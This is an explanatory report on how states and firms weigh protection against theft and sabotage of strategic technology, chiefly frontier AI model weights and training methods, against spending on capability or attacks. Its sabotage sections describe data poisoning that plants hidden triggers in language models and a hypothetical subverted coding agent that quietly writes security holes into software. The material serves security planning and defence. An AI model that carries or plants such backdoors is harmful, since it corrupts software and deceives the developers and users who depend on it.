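# Weighing protection against technology theft and sabotage against offensive spending

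## The choice between protecting a technology and outspending a rival

States and firms that compete over a strategic technology have to divide their money between protecting it and improving it to get ahead of rivals. The technology may be a weapon, a jet engine or a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). Protection means any measure that makes theft or sabotage of one's own technology less likely or less damaging.

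A programme with one dollar left to spend can protect its own systems against theft and sabotage by a rival, or buy more computing power or engineers' time to finish sooner. If it belongs to a state, it can also put the dollar towards breaking into the rival's laboratory. Each use is meant to keep or widen the programme's lead, the number of months by which it is ahead. The three uses can therefore be compared in months of lead, although they affect it in quite different ways.

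### Theft and sabotage

A rival steals a technology by obtaining it, or the knowledge to reproduce it, without the owner's consent. The owner still has the technology afterwards. A rival sabotages a technology by delaying, degrading or corrupting it.

The owner's lead is the time between when it reaches a capability and when its rival does. Theft shortens the lead by speeding up the rival, and sabotage shortens it by slowing the owner. The think tank IAPS estimates in *After Mythos* that China's AI ecosystem is roughly seven to eight months behind the US frontier. If the lead is eight months, a theft that saves the rival five months reduces it to three, and so does sabotage that delays the owner by five months.

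The owner is much worse off after the sabotage than after the theft. After the theft, it still gets its model on the planned date and can sell it or use it for research. With sabotage, it loses five months of that use and falls behind every competitor, including those with no part in the attack. Theft mainly helps the thief, unless the thief shares the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that an adversary could strip the safeguards from a stolen model and redistribute it at scale.

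Months of delay are a poor measure of the harm from some kinds of sabotage. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish attacks that make a model less capable, which ordinary performance tests tend to catch, from "subversion", in which attackers plant behaviour that serves them. Both are sabotage in the sense above because they corrupt the owner's technology. In the paper's invented scenario, a subverted coding agent writes subtle security holes into American software for nine months before anyone notices. Government and industry then have to rewrite years of infrastructure, so the AI company's delay is only a small part of the harm.

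Researchers disagree somewhat about how seriously to take sabotage of AI. Banerjee and Aarne think states are unlikely to invest heavily in degrading rival models at current capability levels, because AI is not yet instrumental to weapons development, but they expect the incentive to grow as it becomes so. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, plan for a laboratory close to automating its own AI research, and they assume that hostile states would have strong incentives either to acquire that capability or to deny it to others. These positions differ mostly in the period they consider. A planner whose programme will run for several years can reasonably give theft more weight at the start, but has no good reason to disregard sabotage.

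### Two meanings of offensive spending

Offensive spending includes both capability spending, which improves one's own technology or develops it sooner, and attack spending, which buys the means to steal from, sabotage or retaliate against a rival.

Brundage notes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that the Stuxnet attack, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, reportedly cost around a billion dollars, and he expects single AI training runs to cost more than that soon, if they do not already. An analyst could count both as offensive spending, but the total would be useless because the two have different effects. A training run speeds up its owner's progress and creates something worth stealing, while an attack like Stuxnet delays a rival and invites retaliation.

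Spending on capability makes protection more valuable, since a programme that cannot keep its results is partly building for its rival. Spending on sabotage has no such effect, although stolen technology also needs guarding once it is brought home. Attack spending is also less available to companies, which generally cannot break into a competitor's network without committing a crime. Published budgets mostly cover attack spending. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a US Department of Defense allocation of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and alleged North Korean spending of $400 million to $800 million. These figures give an idea of the resources behind state operations, but not of what another dollar of computing power would have returned. Protection has to beat the best alternative use of the money, so capability and attack spending should be assessed separately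 rather than averaged.

### What attackers go after in AI

A trained AI model consists of weights, the numbers that training produces. RAND chose weights as the asset to guard because they condense the whole investment in data, computing and method into a single file, though one terabytes in size. Training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million. To run a stolen model, a thief with the weights would need only its architecture, which the weights might reveal, and computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). These figures are from 2024, but the large gap between training and running costs is what makes weights attractive to thieves.

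*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives a reason to place a lower value on stolen model weights. If developers stop scaling up training and spend the money on running models for longer, a thief saves only the training cost and must still pay the larger cost of running the model. The argument assumes that training compute levels off at around GPT-4's scale, but *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that training compute for frontier models is growing roughly fivefold a year. Even if training compute keeps growing, weights are worth less to a thief who is short of chips.

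A rival can also copy a model without obtaining its weights, by training another model on its outputs. This is called distillation, and it requires little more than a customer's access. Brundage doubts that developers can block it without making their products less useful. He also thinks people overstate its effect. He points out that even if DeepSeek's R1 drew partly on an OpenAI model, it still trailed OpenAI's best on various benchmarks.

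Rivals can steal know-how as well as weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, whereas a stolen training method improves every model the thief builds afterwards, if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. Stealing a method therefore speeds up the rival's progress, rather than shortening the lead once as stealing weights does. Someone can also leak a method in conversation at a party, which is impossible with terabytes of weights.

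The main way to sabotage a model is data poisoning, which means placing harmful examples in its training data. The attacker may not need to enter the owner's network, because developers collect much of that data from public sources. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number did not rise with the size of the model, so diluting the malicious documents in a bigger training set offers little protection.

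### The five security levels

How much protection a programme needs depends on which attackers it faces. RAND defined five security levels for protecting model weights, SL1 to SL5, each by the class of attacker that a system at that level should withstand. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later extended the levels to know-how, using the same five classes of attacker.

| Level | Attacker it assumes | People | Time | Budget for one operation |
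|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic effort | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
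| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public expertise | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The budgets are for the attacker, and defending against an attack can cost more or less than mounting it. An SL3 insider has far less money than a syndicate but makes up for it with access. At SL4 and SL5, the attacker also has state infrastructure, legal cover and the power to intercept communications. The claim of protection is also more tentative at SL5. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard state operations, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of the top-priority ones. The leading cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred SL4-class operations a year, and a defence that usually stops a single operation may fail against a long series.

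Frontier companies are at about SL3, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an analysis of security for unreleased models. That leaves them vulnerable to the state agencies in the bottom two rows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but this is weak evidence that none has occurred, because the attackers who could get past SL3 are also those best able to hide a theft.

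RAND's original security levels barely cover sabotage. RAND considered only the theft or copying of weights, not the poisoning of training data, so a laboratory could meet the SL4 benchmark and still train on corrupted text. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues also covers the integrity and availability of models, as well as their secrecy.

### Three kinds of protection

Hardware checks build the defence into the machine. The best known is secure boot, a start-up process in which a device runs only software whose digital signature it has verified. These checks protect against tampering, and against theft when the thief needs to run his own code on the owner's machines.

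Protective poisoning means planting false or harmful content in one's own assets so that they fail or mislead whoever steals them. It uses the saboteur's method to reduce what a thief gains, but it does not prevent the theft. It does nothing against an attacker who only wants to delay the owner.

Secure facilities with vetted staff restrict who and what can get near the technology. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), for example, proposes purpose-built SL5 data centres for trained models. This kind of protection can cover know-how, which people carry in their heads and signature checks cannot contain. It also interferes with daily work more than other kinds do. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that strong measures were costly but necessary against capable states. They disagreed about whether the benefit justified the cost in a given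 organisation.

### Who decides, and what they stand to lose

Money for protection, capability and attacks seldom comes from one budget. A firm decides how much to spend on its own protection and capability. A government programme office typically controls the same two kinds of spending for one project and is responsible for that project's schedule and cost. Intelligence and military agencies control attack spending. Only the government as a whole can trade all three against each other.

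A developer and its country also have different stakes. *AI Security Priorities* notes that theft can imperil both the developer's business and the country's competitiveness, but the developer directly feels only the harm to its business. Brundage describes an extreme case in which attackers steal from a company and the public never finds out, so users and national security suffer while the company faces no direct consequences. By contrast, when a protection slows work, the company loses progress immediately. Brundage thinks a measure that slowed research by 50 per cent, or drove researchers to a competitor, would be untenable for any firm acting alone.

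In a hypothetical case, a protection costs a firm $20 million directly and $60 million through slower work, and it lowers the chance of a theft by ten percentage points. The theft would cost the firm $500 million and the rest of the country $2 billion. The firm declines the protection because it would save only $50 million in expected losses, less than the $80 million cost. The country as a whole would save $250 million in expected losses, so it should want the protection. The country's costs may also be lower than the firm's, because when a slowed firm loses customers to a domestic competitor, part of its loss is the competitor's gain. A firm deciding alone will therefore tend to give too little weight to the harm from theft and too much to the harm from delay.

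Advocates of light regulation argue that companies need no onerous rules because they already have strong reasons to avoid Chinese domination and technical catastrophe, according to a 2025 commentary in War on the Rocks. These incentives do work well in places. Banerjee and Aarne observe that the market is good at keeping services running, since an outage loses revenue the same day, but they find it much less reliable at preventing hidden corruption of a model. Firms seem to have a strong incentive to prevent losses that are quick and visible to customers, but state espionage generally doesn't cause losses of that kind.

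Governments can close the gap by compelling firms or by paying them. Another report from RAND describes four arrangements: government-enforced standards, a government programme that authorises developers for federal use, an industry consortium that certifies its members, and self-regulation with closer government help. Nobody yet has a firm price for the strongest protections, and IAPS proposes a small pilot to test the feasibility and cost of advanced security for running models.

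### The steps of the method

Whoever decides should first settle whose losses count, the firm's or the nation's. The rest can then go in this order.

1. Estimate the expected loss from theft and, separately, from sabotage, against the class of attacker that the programme actually faces. Months of lead serve for most of it, with money for damage that months do not capture.
2. Cost each protection, adding its slowdown cost to its price. Brundage thinks that for AI companies the slowdown is the larger part.
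3. Estimate what capability spending returns, and then what attack spending returns.
4. Compare marginal returns, meaning what the next dollar adds in each use, as distinct from the average over all the dollars already spent. Each protection has a break-even cost, above which it stops being worth buying.
5. Work through the rival's response and correct the earlier estimates. A rival who can no longer steal may build faster or turn to sabotage, and one who comes under attack may strike back.

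## Estimating what theft and sabotage would cost

An owner can estimate its expected loss from theft by multiplying three numbers:

> Expected loss from theft = chance of theft × months of lead lost × value of a month of lead

To find the months of lead lost, take the present lead and subtract the time the thief needs to absorb what it took, that is, to turn a stolen file or blueprint into something that works. If the lead is eight months and absorption takes one, the owner loses seven. The loss is smaller if the rival could have got the same thing sooner by distillation, by hiring people who know how to make it, or by rediscovering it. The theft then saves the rival only the wait for that other route:

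> Months of lead lost = months until the rival would have had it anyway − months to absorb the stolen copy

If the subtraction gives a negative number, the loss is zero.

Suppose a firm puts the chance of losing its model weights this year at 10 per cent and values a month of lead at $200 million. If a rival would need eight months to match the model on its own but only one month to put stolen weights to use, seven months of lead are at stake and the expected loss is $140 million. If the rival could match the model in five months by distilling it, only four months are at stake and the expected loss falls to $80 million. If the rival is also short of chips and would need four months to put the weights to use, one month is at stake and the expected loss is $20 million. The firm's own defences are the same in all three cases. Most of the work in estimating theft losses is judging what the rival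 can do, which the firm usually knows less about than its own systems.

Analysts can easily count distillation twice. A measured lag, such as IAPS's figure of seven to eight months between China and the US frontier, already includes whatever Chinese firms have gained by distilling American models. An analyst who starts from that figure should subtract more for distillation only if it is likely to become more effective. If the analyst starts instead from the time the rival would need working alone, they should subtract all the time distillation saves.

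### How likely a theft is

No theft of frontier weights had been publicly confirmed up to December 2025, but this rules out only the highest estimates of how likely theft is. Suppose five laboratories have each held valuable weights for three years, which makes fifteen laboratory-years without a known theft. If every theft would have become public, the annual chance of theft per laboratory is probably below about 18 per cent, because a record of no thefts would occur less than one time in twenty if the chance were higher. If only half of all thefts would have become public, the limit rises to about 36 per cent.

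An analyst can also calculate the chance of theft or sabotage from the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If one operation has a 2 per cent chance of success, ten operations have an 18 per cent chance of at least one success, and fifty have a 64 per cent chance. RAND estimates that each leading cyber power can mount over a hundred serious operations a year, so that many attempts on one target is conceivable, although a state has many other targets. The calculation wrongly assumes that the attempts are independent. Fifty attempts on one sound defence may all fail for the same reason, while an intruder who fails may learn something for the next try. It is more honest to use a range in the calculation, say 5 to 30 per cent, and see whether the decision changes.

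Courts have established more about the theft of know-how. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding uploaded more than a thousand confidential documents about Google's AI supercomputing architecture to a personal account, according to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief. He was building AI companies in China at the time and told investors in Beijing that he could replicate the architecture. The writers, who sell secure communications software, call it the first American conviction on AI-specific economic espionage charges. The case shows that one employee with ordinary access can take a great deal, so the chance of losing documents is probably well above the chance of losing weights. It doesn't show how many months the documents could have saved anyone.

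### What East Germany gained from espionage

The best measurement of the months of lead lost to theft comes from the Cold War. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, studied what East German industry gained from informants in the West between 1970 and 1989. They measured total factor productivity, the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

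In a 2017 working paper, Glitz and Meyersson tested whether East Germany's productivity gap with West Germany narrowed faster in sectors that had recently received more stolen information. They used the records of the Stasi, East Germany's state security ministry. The records, which survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck, list 189,725 items of scientific and technical information, each with its date, source and keywords. They used the keywords to assign items to 16 industrial sectors. They controlled for each sector's patent applications, as a stand-in for its own research, and for how far behind West Germany it had started.

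One worry is that the Stasi may have directed its spies towards industries that were about to improve anyway. Glitz and Meyersson addressed this by counting only informants already in place at the start of the period and, separately, by using cases in which an informant suddenly stopped reporting. Both checks gave somewhat larger effects than the main estimate. Glitz and Meyersson also tested for an effect on the gap between West Germany and other developed countries and, as expected, found none.

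The published estimate is that, without the espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. In the working paper, the average gap, 189 per cent in 1989, would have been 6.3 percentage points wider, which implies a ratio only two or three per cent lower. The two calculations may not be strictly comparable, but they draw on the same archive. The published figure is the better one to use, with a wide margin of uncertainty.

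If productivity grows by 2 per cent a year (an assumption chosen only for illustration), the 13.3 per cent equals about seven years of growth, and the two or three per cent equals between one year and eighteen months. East Germany gained that much from two decades of spying by a network of almost 3,000 informants, and it still finished far behind.

The gains from theft were largest in sectors already close to the West German technological frontier, so a strong follower has more to gain from a given theft than a weak one. The gains also came mainly from relatively few high-quality items. An owner should therefore estimate the loss for each important secret separately, because the volume of stolen material is a poor guide to the damage.

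Glitz and Meyersson also found that espionage tended to crowd out East Germany's own research, so a thief may gain time now and lose some of it later. The historian Kristie Macrakis concluded from the Stasi files that the programme ultimately failed because the secrecy of espionage clashed with the openness that science needs. Glitz and Meyersson judge it a success once they count everything it delivered. Their result is more persuasive on productivity up to 1989, but it cannot show whether the weakened research base would have done more harm in the 1990s, because East Germany ceased to exist in 1990.

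### Why stolen weapon designs are hard to copy

Evidence from weapons suggests that technology takes much longer to absorb. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) compares two attempts to copy the leading weapon of the day. Imperial Germany tried to match HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship of 1906, and China tried to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter.

Germany caught up with Britain in three to five years, despite having little access to British know-how and making poor use of what it had. China commissioned its J-20 fighter in 2017, about twenty years after starting work, and Gilli and Gilli judge that it was still inferior to the F-22. China should have had the easier task, because its hackers took some fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011, including designs of US stealth fighters. It also recruited engineers who had worked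 for Western aerospace firms and obtained the wreck of an American F-117 stealth aircraft that crashed in Serbia.

"Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" argues that weapons have become harder to copy because they are more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. A country can't use stolen drawings of one without specialised laboratories, machine tools and staff. The Soviet Union learned from the John Walker spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them.

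Much of the necessary knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people learn it from experience and cannot fully write it down. It is spread across large organisations, so a defector could bring only a fraction of what a copier needs. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, a newer American stealth fighter. Even the original owner can lose such knowledge. When the United States tried to remake Fogbank, a material used in its nuclear warheads, few records remained and most of the experts had left. The work took ten years and cost more than $90 million.

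Critics have questioned how widely the argument applies. A 2019 review in The Diplomat points out that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade, through which military technology also spreads. The political scientist Robert Farley asked whether the Dreadnought was simply a type of innovation that is easy to copy. Gilli and Gilli replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that types of innovation differ, but growing complexity matters more over 150 years. It is hard to tell these explanations apart with only two cases.

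Their estimate of what China saved is weaker. They put the saving at 14 to 20 per cent, but the unit costs they quote, $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and around $143 million for an F-22, imply 16 to 30 per cent. The cost of building one more aircraft is also a poor guide to what the theft saved in development.

### The dispute over the F-35

American officials and analysts disagree about how much the theft of F-35 data helped China. James Anderson, a former acting under secretary of defense for policy, said in 2023 that China had spent over a decade pursuing data on the aircraft and had used some of it in the J-20, which he called "more advanced than it otherwise would be" (The Aviationist, *Let's Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology*, 2023). Matt McInnis of the Institute for the Study of War estimated that espionage and Russian help had together cut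 China's technology gap with the West from 20 or 30 years to 10 or 15. The Aviationist leans towards Gilli and Gilli's view, because blueprints of some core technologies are hardly enough for a rival to build an equal weapon.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Anderson compares the J-20 with what China would have built without the theft, while Gilli and Gilli compare it with the F-22. An owner needs Anderson's comparison to estimate the lead lost, but Anderson does not quantify it. McInnis's figures imply a reduction of 10 to 15 years, which is best read as an upper limit on the effect of espionage because it includes the Russian contribution.

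The theft may have saved China a lot of time on the J-20, even though the aircraft still took twenty years. China's own experience of building combat aircraft was limited to Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Working alone, it might have needed thirty years, or only twenty-two. Gilli and Gilli have good evidence that theft did not let China catch up, but much less evidence of how far it shortened the American lead.

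The engine is a more useful guide to absorption time. China spent about $22 billion on developing an engine for its combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015 and was still struggling in 2019. By 2023 a Chinese engine had replaced the Russian one in the J-20, but only as a stopgap, and the intended engine was still in flight tests. A thief cannot absorb a complex technology until it masters the hardest part that it can neither buy nor do without. An owner should identify that part and estimate how long the thief would need to master it.

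### What a thief of AI gains

A model's weights are very nearly a finished product, whereas a fighter jet's blueprints only describe how to build one. A thief with enough chips and competent engineers could probably run a stolen model within weeks, without knowing how to train one. Absorption time is therefore short for weights, and the loss depends mainly on how soon the rival would have had an equal model anyway. Stolen training methods and hardware designs are more like blueprints, because the thief still has to use them to build the product.

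| What the thief takes | What it still needs | Other routes to the same thing | Likely effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a released model | Chips to run it | Distillation, openly published models | A single loss, no larger than the present lag |
| Weights of an unreleased model | Chips to run it | Few until release | A larger loss, especially if the model speeds up research |
| Training methods | Chips, data and skilled engineers | Hiring, rediscovery | A smaller gain that recurs with each new model |
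| Hardware and system designs | Suppliers, factories, engineers with experience | Hiring, purchase | A slow gain, closer to the weapons cases |

The lag of follower models puts a rough ceiling on the gain from stealing the weights of a released model. If Chinese developers are seven or eight months behind, a Chinese thief cannot gain much more than that by stealing a model already on sale. Some people think the lag is far shorter. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said in 2026 that GLM-5.2, an openly published model from the Chinese company Z.AI, was as good as the models then available from OpenAI and Anthropic. If he is right, stealing a released American model would gain a Chinese rival almost nothing. But he was comparing one model with the products then on sale, while IAPS estimated the position of the whole Chinese industry. A planner could reasonably test lags of both zero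 and eight months.

Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post that he describes as hastily written, doubts that frontier weights are worth much if open models trail by only a couple of months. He sees more value in stealing an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. In his hypothetical case, OpenAI has a model in internal use that makes research five times faster. A thief that had the model for six months could do thirty months of research at its old pace, a gain of twenty-four. Real gains would be smaller, because experiments need chips as well as ideas and the owner would be working faster too. Even so, the thief in this case could gain more time than the lag it started with. The loss also grows with the time between internal use and release. If a laboratory uses a model for three months before selling it, a thief that takes it on the first day gains up to three months more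 than one that waits for the launch.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Chinese companies are already copying American models through distillation, according to three US agencies. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a warning published on 8 September, names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies allegedly evaded regional restrictions by buying access through a grey market of intermediaries.

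The agencies say that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development. They say, for example, that Moonshot used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model, and that Z.AI improved its models' step-by-step reasoning with a large volume of output it had collected from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 (Help Net Security, *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, 2026).

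If the chance is close to 100 per cent, the expected loss is the months of lead lost times the value of a month. The agencies give no figure for the months. They say only that firms which distil see "significantly shorter AI development timelines" and lower costs.

The agencies list GPT-5 among the sources that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 only that August. They may mean later versions of the DeepSeek models. The list is better evidence that DeepSeek distilled American models than of how much each model contributed. Brundage's observation that R1 still trailed OpenAI's best model is also evidence against distillation having had a very large effect, at least for early 2025.

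Distillation campaigns also affect the estimate for stolen weights, because a company that can copy much of a released model by paying for access has less reason to steal the weights. If American developers find ways to stop distillation, a rival would need more time to match the model without stealing it, so a theft would become more valuable. An owner should therefore recalculate its expected losses from theft after closing off distillation, because the weights will need more protection.

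### What a month of lead is worth

The value of a month is the least certain of the three numbers. For a firm, it is roughly the extra profit from one more month without an equal competitor. A firm that earns $300 million a month from a model, and expects to lose a third of that once a rival offers the same thing, should value the month at $100 million. A government has no market figure to use, but it can look at what it already pays to go faster. If it willingly spends $1 billion to bring a programme forward by two months, it values each month at $500 million or more.

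The cost of a theft also depends on who the thief is. Banerjee argues that Russia could not sell access to a stolen OpenAI model at a competitive price, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. If so, OpenAI would lose little business to the theft. But Russia could still remove the safeguards and use the model for surveillance or weapons development, and the estimate has to include that harm as a separate sum of money. An owner with several possible thieves should therefore do the calculation for each of them and add up the results, without double-counting any harm that more than one would cause.

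Some months are also worth more than others. Thiergart and colleagues plan for a laboratory close to automating its own research, and a month then could be worth many ordinary ones. Multiplying months by a fixed value works for small, near-term losses but becomes unreliable over longer periods.

### Estimating the loss from sabotage

The calculation for sabotage has more parts, because the owner can lose work it has already done.

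> Expected loss from sabotage = chance of sabotage × (cost of delay + cost of rework + cost of lost trust)

Delay is the time before the programme can run again. Rework is the work the owner has to repeat because the corrupted system may have spoiled it. Lost trust covers customers who leave, systems that users must check or replace, and the owner's doubts about its results. The owner should use a higher value per month for sabotage than for theft, because sabotage delays the owner's own work.

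The longer an attack goes undetected, the more work has to be repeated and the more trust is lost. For example, an attack might have a 5 per cent chance of occurring and stop work for one month, with each month of the owner's progress worth $300 million. The example assumes that half the work done between the attack and its discovery has to be repeated, and that each undetected month costs another $50 million in lost trust. The table gives the result for three detection times.

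| Time to detection | Delay | Rework | Lost trust | Total if it happens | Expected loss at 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300 million | $0 | $0 | $300 million | $15 million |
| 1 month | $300 million | $150 million | $50 million | $500 million | $25 million |
| 12 months | $300 million | $1,800 million | $600 million | $2,700 million | $135 million |

The same attack costs nine times as much when the owner takes a year to find it. Time to detection can range from days to years, so for hidden attacks it is usually the most important number to estimate accurately. Cutting it from twelve months to six lowers the expected loss from $135 million to $75 million, almost as much as halving the chance of attack would.

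The strikes on data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 belong in the top row. An operator knows at once when a strike hits a building. It loses computing capacity until it can repair the site or move the work, but it has no reason to distrust models whose copies survive elsewhere. The cost can still be very large if replacement chips are scarce. The chance of a strike depends mostly on location and on war, so it is best to estimate it in two steps. If there is a 5 per cent chance of war in the region and a 20 per cent chance that a given site is hit during it, the overall chance of a hit on that site is 1 per cent.

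Poisoned training data belongs nearer the bottom row. In the Anthropic experiment, 250 malicious documents planted a hidden trigger in models of every size tested, so an owner should not lower its estimate of the chance of successful poisoning just because its next model has more training data. A hidden trigger also does nothing until someone uses it, so ordinary performance tests may miss it for a long time. Stuxnet also depended on staying hidden while it did damage.

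The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models are thought to have. The planted behaviour was simple, since the trigger only made the model produce gibberish. The researchers did not establish that the same number of documents would plant something more harmful, such as a habit of writing insecure code. They also controlled the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get its documents past the developer's screening. The result is a good reason to take poisoning seriously at any scale, but we can't use it to estimate how likely a real attack is to succeed.

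Lost trust can be costly even when no sabotage took place. A laboratory that finds an intruder had access to its training systems for three months may be unable to prove that the intruder changed nothing. It must then either go back to an older copy it trusts or carry on with a model it doubts. Either choice incurs part of the cost in the table, so the probability used for rework and lost trust should include credible suspicions as well as actual attacks.

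### How estimates go wrong

Many discussions of espionage begin with a national total. Keith Alexander, a former director of the National Security Agency, worried that cyber espionage could lead to "the greatest transfer of wealth in history". Glitz and Meyersson's working paper quotes annual costs of around $19 billion for the United States and €11.8 billion for Germany, and notes that both come from the lower end of a wide range. Even an accurate total wouldn't help someone decide how to protect one model or one aircraft. It combines thefts that ruined a business with thefts of technology that the thief never managed to use, and it doesn't show how much of the loss a given protection would prevent.

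Some estimates also treat the thief's gain as the victim's loss. ITIF (2020), a US technology policy think tank, cited a return of more than 500 to 1 on the Stasi's spending, with an €11 million programme producing gains in the billions. It took the figure from another version of Glitz and Meyersson's working paper. Yet Glitz and Meyersson found no effect of the espionage on West German productivity growth, and they point out that East and West German industries competed very little for the same customers. In a close race the thief's gain does reduce the owner's lead, but the owner has to show that the two compete before counting that gain as its own loss.

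The loss from a stolen model depends on what the rival does with the copy and how soon the rival would have had an equal model. It is therefore also a mistake to price the theft at what the victim spent on development, since the victim still has the model. The loss may be a small fraction of the training cost if rivals will match the model in a month, or many times that cost if the model is unreleased and speeds up research.

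The thief's published costs can mislead in the same way. DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million has led people to think its models were cheap to create. The US agencies object that the figure leaves out the true cost of data that DeepSeek obtained by distillation. If they are right, $5.6 million is roughly what the last stage costs a company that already has such data. An owner who used that figure to estimate how quickly a rival could catch up on its own would underestimate its lead, and therefore how much a theft could take away.

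## What secure boot and other hardware protections cost and stop

After estimating its expected losses from theft and sabotage, an owner needs to work out how much each protection would reduce them and what it would cost. Most computers come with secure boot, so its main costs come later, when the owner has to manage keys and revoke trust in faulty software.

### How secure boot works

A computer runs several programs before its operating system starts. An attacker who replaces one of them with malware, called a bootkit, can control everything that loads afterwards and evade antivirus software.

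Secure boot prevents this by checking each program's digital signature before running it. To sign a program, its maker computes a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the file, and signs the hash with a private key. A machine with the matching public key can confirm the signature but cannot forge one. If anyone alters the program, its hash changes and the check fails.

On a typical PC or server the checks form a chain:

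1. The root of trust checks the firmware, which is the software built into the machine. Intel's version, Boot Guard, relies on a key whose hash the manufacturer fuses into the hardware.
2. The firmware checks the drivers it needs and then the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system.
3. The bootloader checks the kernel, the core of the operating system, and hands over to it. Some kernels go on to check further drivers.

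NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) describes the four stores that hold the keys and hashes Secure Boot uses for its checks. UEFI is the industry standard for computer firmware.

| Store | What it holds | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Platform key | One certificate, usually the computer maker's | Changes to all the other stores |
| Key exchange keys | Certificates from the maker and Microsoft | Changes to the allow and deny lists |
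| Allow list | Trusted certificates and hashes | Which programs may run |
| Deny list | Revoked certificates and hashes | Which programs may not run, even with a valid signature |

The firmware runs programs that match the allow list but not the deny list, and it blocks all others. Some machines skip checks on familiar components to start faster, so two machines with identical lists may check different components.

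The stores contain only public certificates. The companies that sign software keep the private keys. Binarly, a firmware security company, recommends keeping these in hardware security modules, devices built to protect keys. Anyone who obtains a private platform key can rewrite the lists and make the machine trust malware.

Revocation withdraws trust from a program after someone finds a flaw in it. An attacker can replace the corrected version with the old one, which still has a valid signature, so the owner has to add the old version to the deny list on every machine.

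Secure boot acts only on the machine itself and gives no one else a way to verify that it is working. Attestation allows this to be checked remotely. A security chip records measurements of the start-up settings and software and signs a report of them, and a remote computer compares the report with the expected values. The check achieves little unless something depends on the result. For example, a model's owner could withhold its decryption keys from any machine that fails.

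### Which attacks it stops

Secure boot mainly defends against sabotage that hides below the operating system and survives a restart. Combined with attestation, it can also shorten the time to detection, which largely determines the cost of hidden sabotage.

Secure boot protects better against theft when it covers accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. Thiergart and colleagues would require accelerators to reject unsigned firmware even when an attacker fully controls the host computer, because altered firmware could disable every other protection on the chip. They would extend the check to all code that runs on the accelerator, so that a thief could not load a program to copy the weights.

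Secure boot does not stop an insider with valid access. Linwei Ding took documents from Google through an ordinary employee's account, and signature checks on Google's servers would not have stopped him. An insider who can approve code for signing is even more dangerous, because the machines will run any code he approves.

Another limit is that a signature shows who approved a program but not whether it is safe. BootHole, a flaw in the widely used Linux bootloader GRUB, let attackers run arbitrary code by giving a validly signed copy of the bootloader a malformed configuration file.

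Secure boot also does not prevent theft through permitted channels, such as a paying customer distilling the model. Nor does it stop data poisoning, because a properly signed training program will learn from poisoned data as readily as from clean data.

### A leaked key on more than 200 models

In July 2024 Binarly revealed that attackers could bypass secure boot on more than 200 device models from Acer, Dell, Gigabyte, Intel and Supermicro. According to a press report quoted in *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (Schneier, 2024), the models shared a platform key, and someone working for several device makers had posted the private half on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, with only a four-character password protecting it.

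The key came from AMI, a firmware supplier, which had created it for testing and expected device makers to replace it. Some of the test certificates contained the words "DO NOT TRUST" or "DO NOT SHIP". Binarly searched tens of thousands of firmware images and found test keys in more than 10 per cent, dating from May 2012 to June 2024. Its full list has almost 900 devices because it covers 22 test keys, but Binarly had found the private half of only one of them in public.

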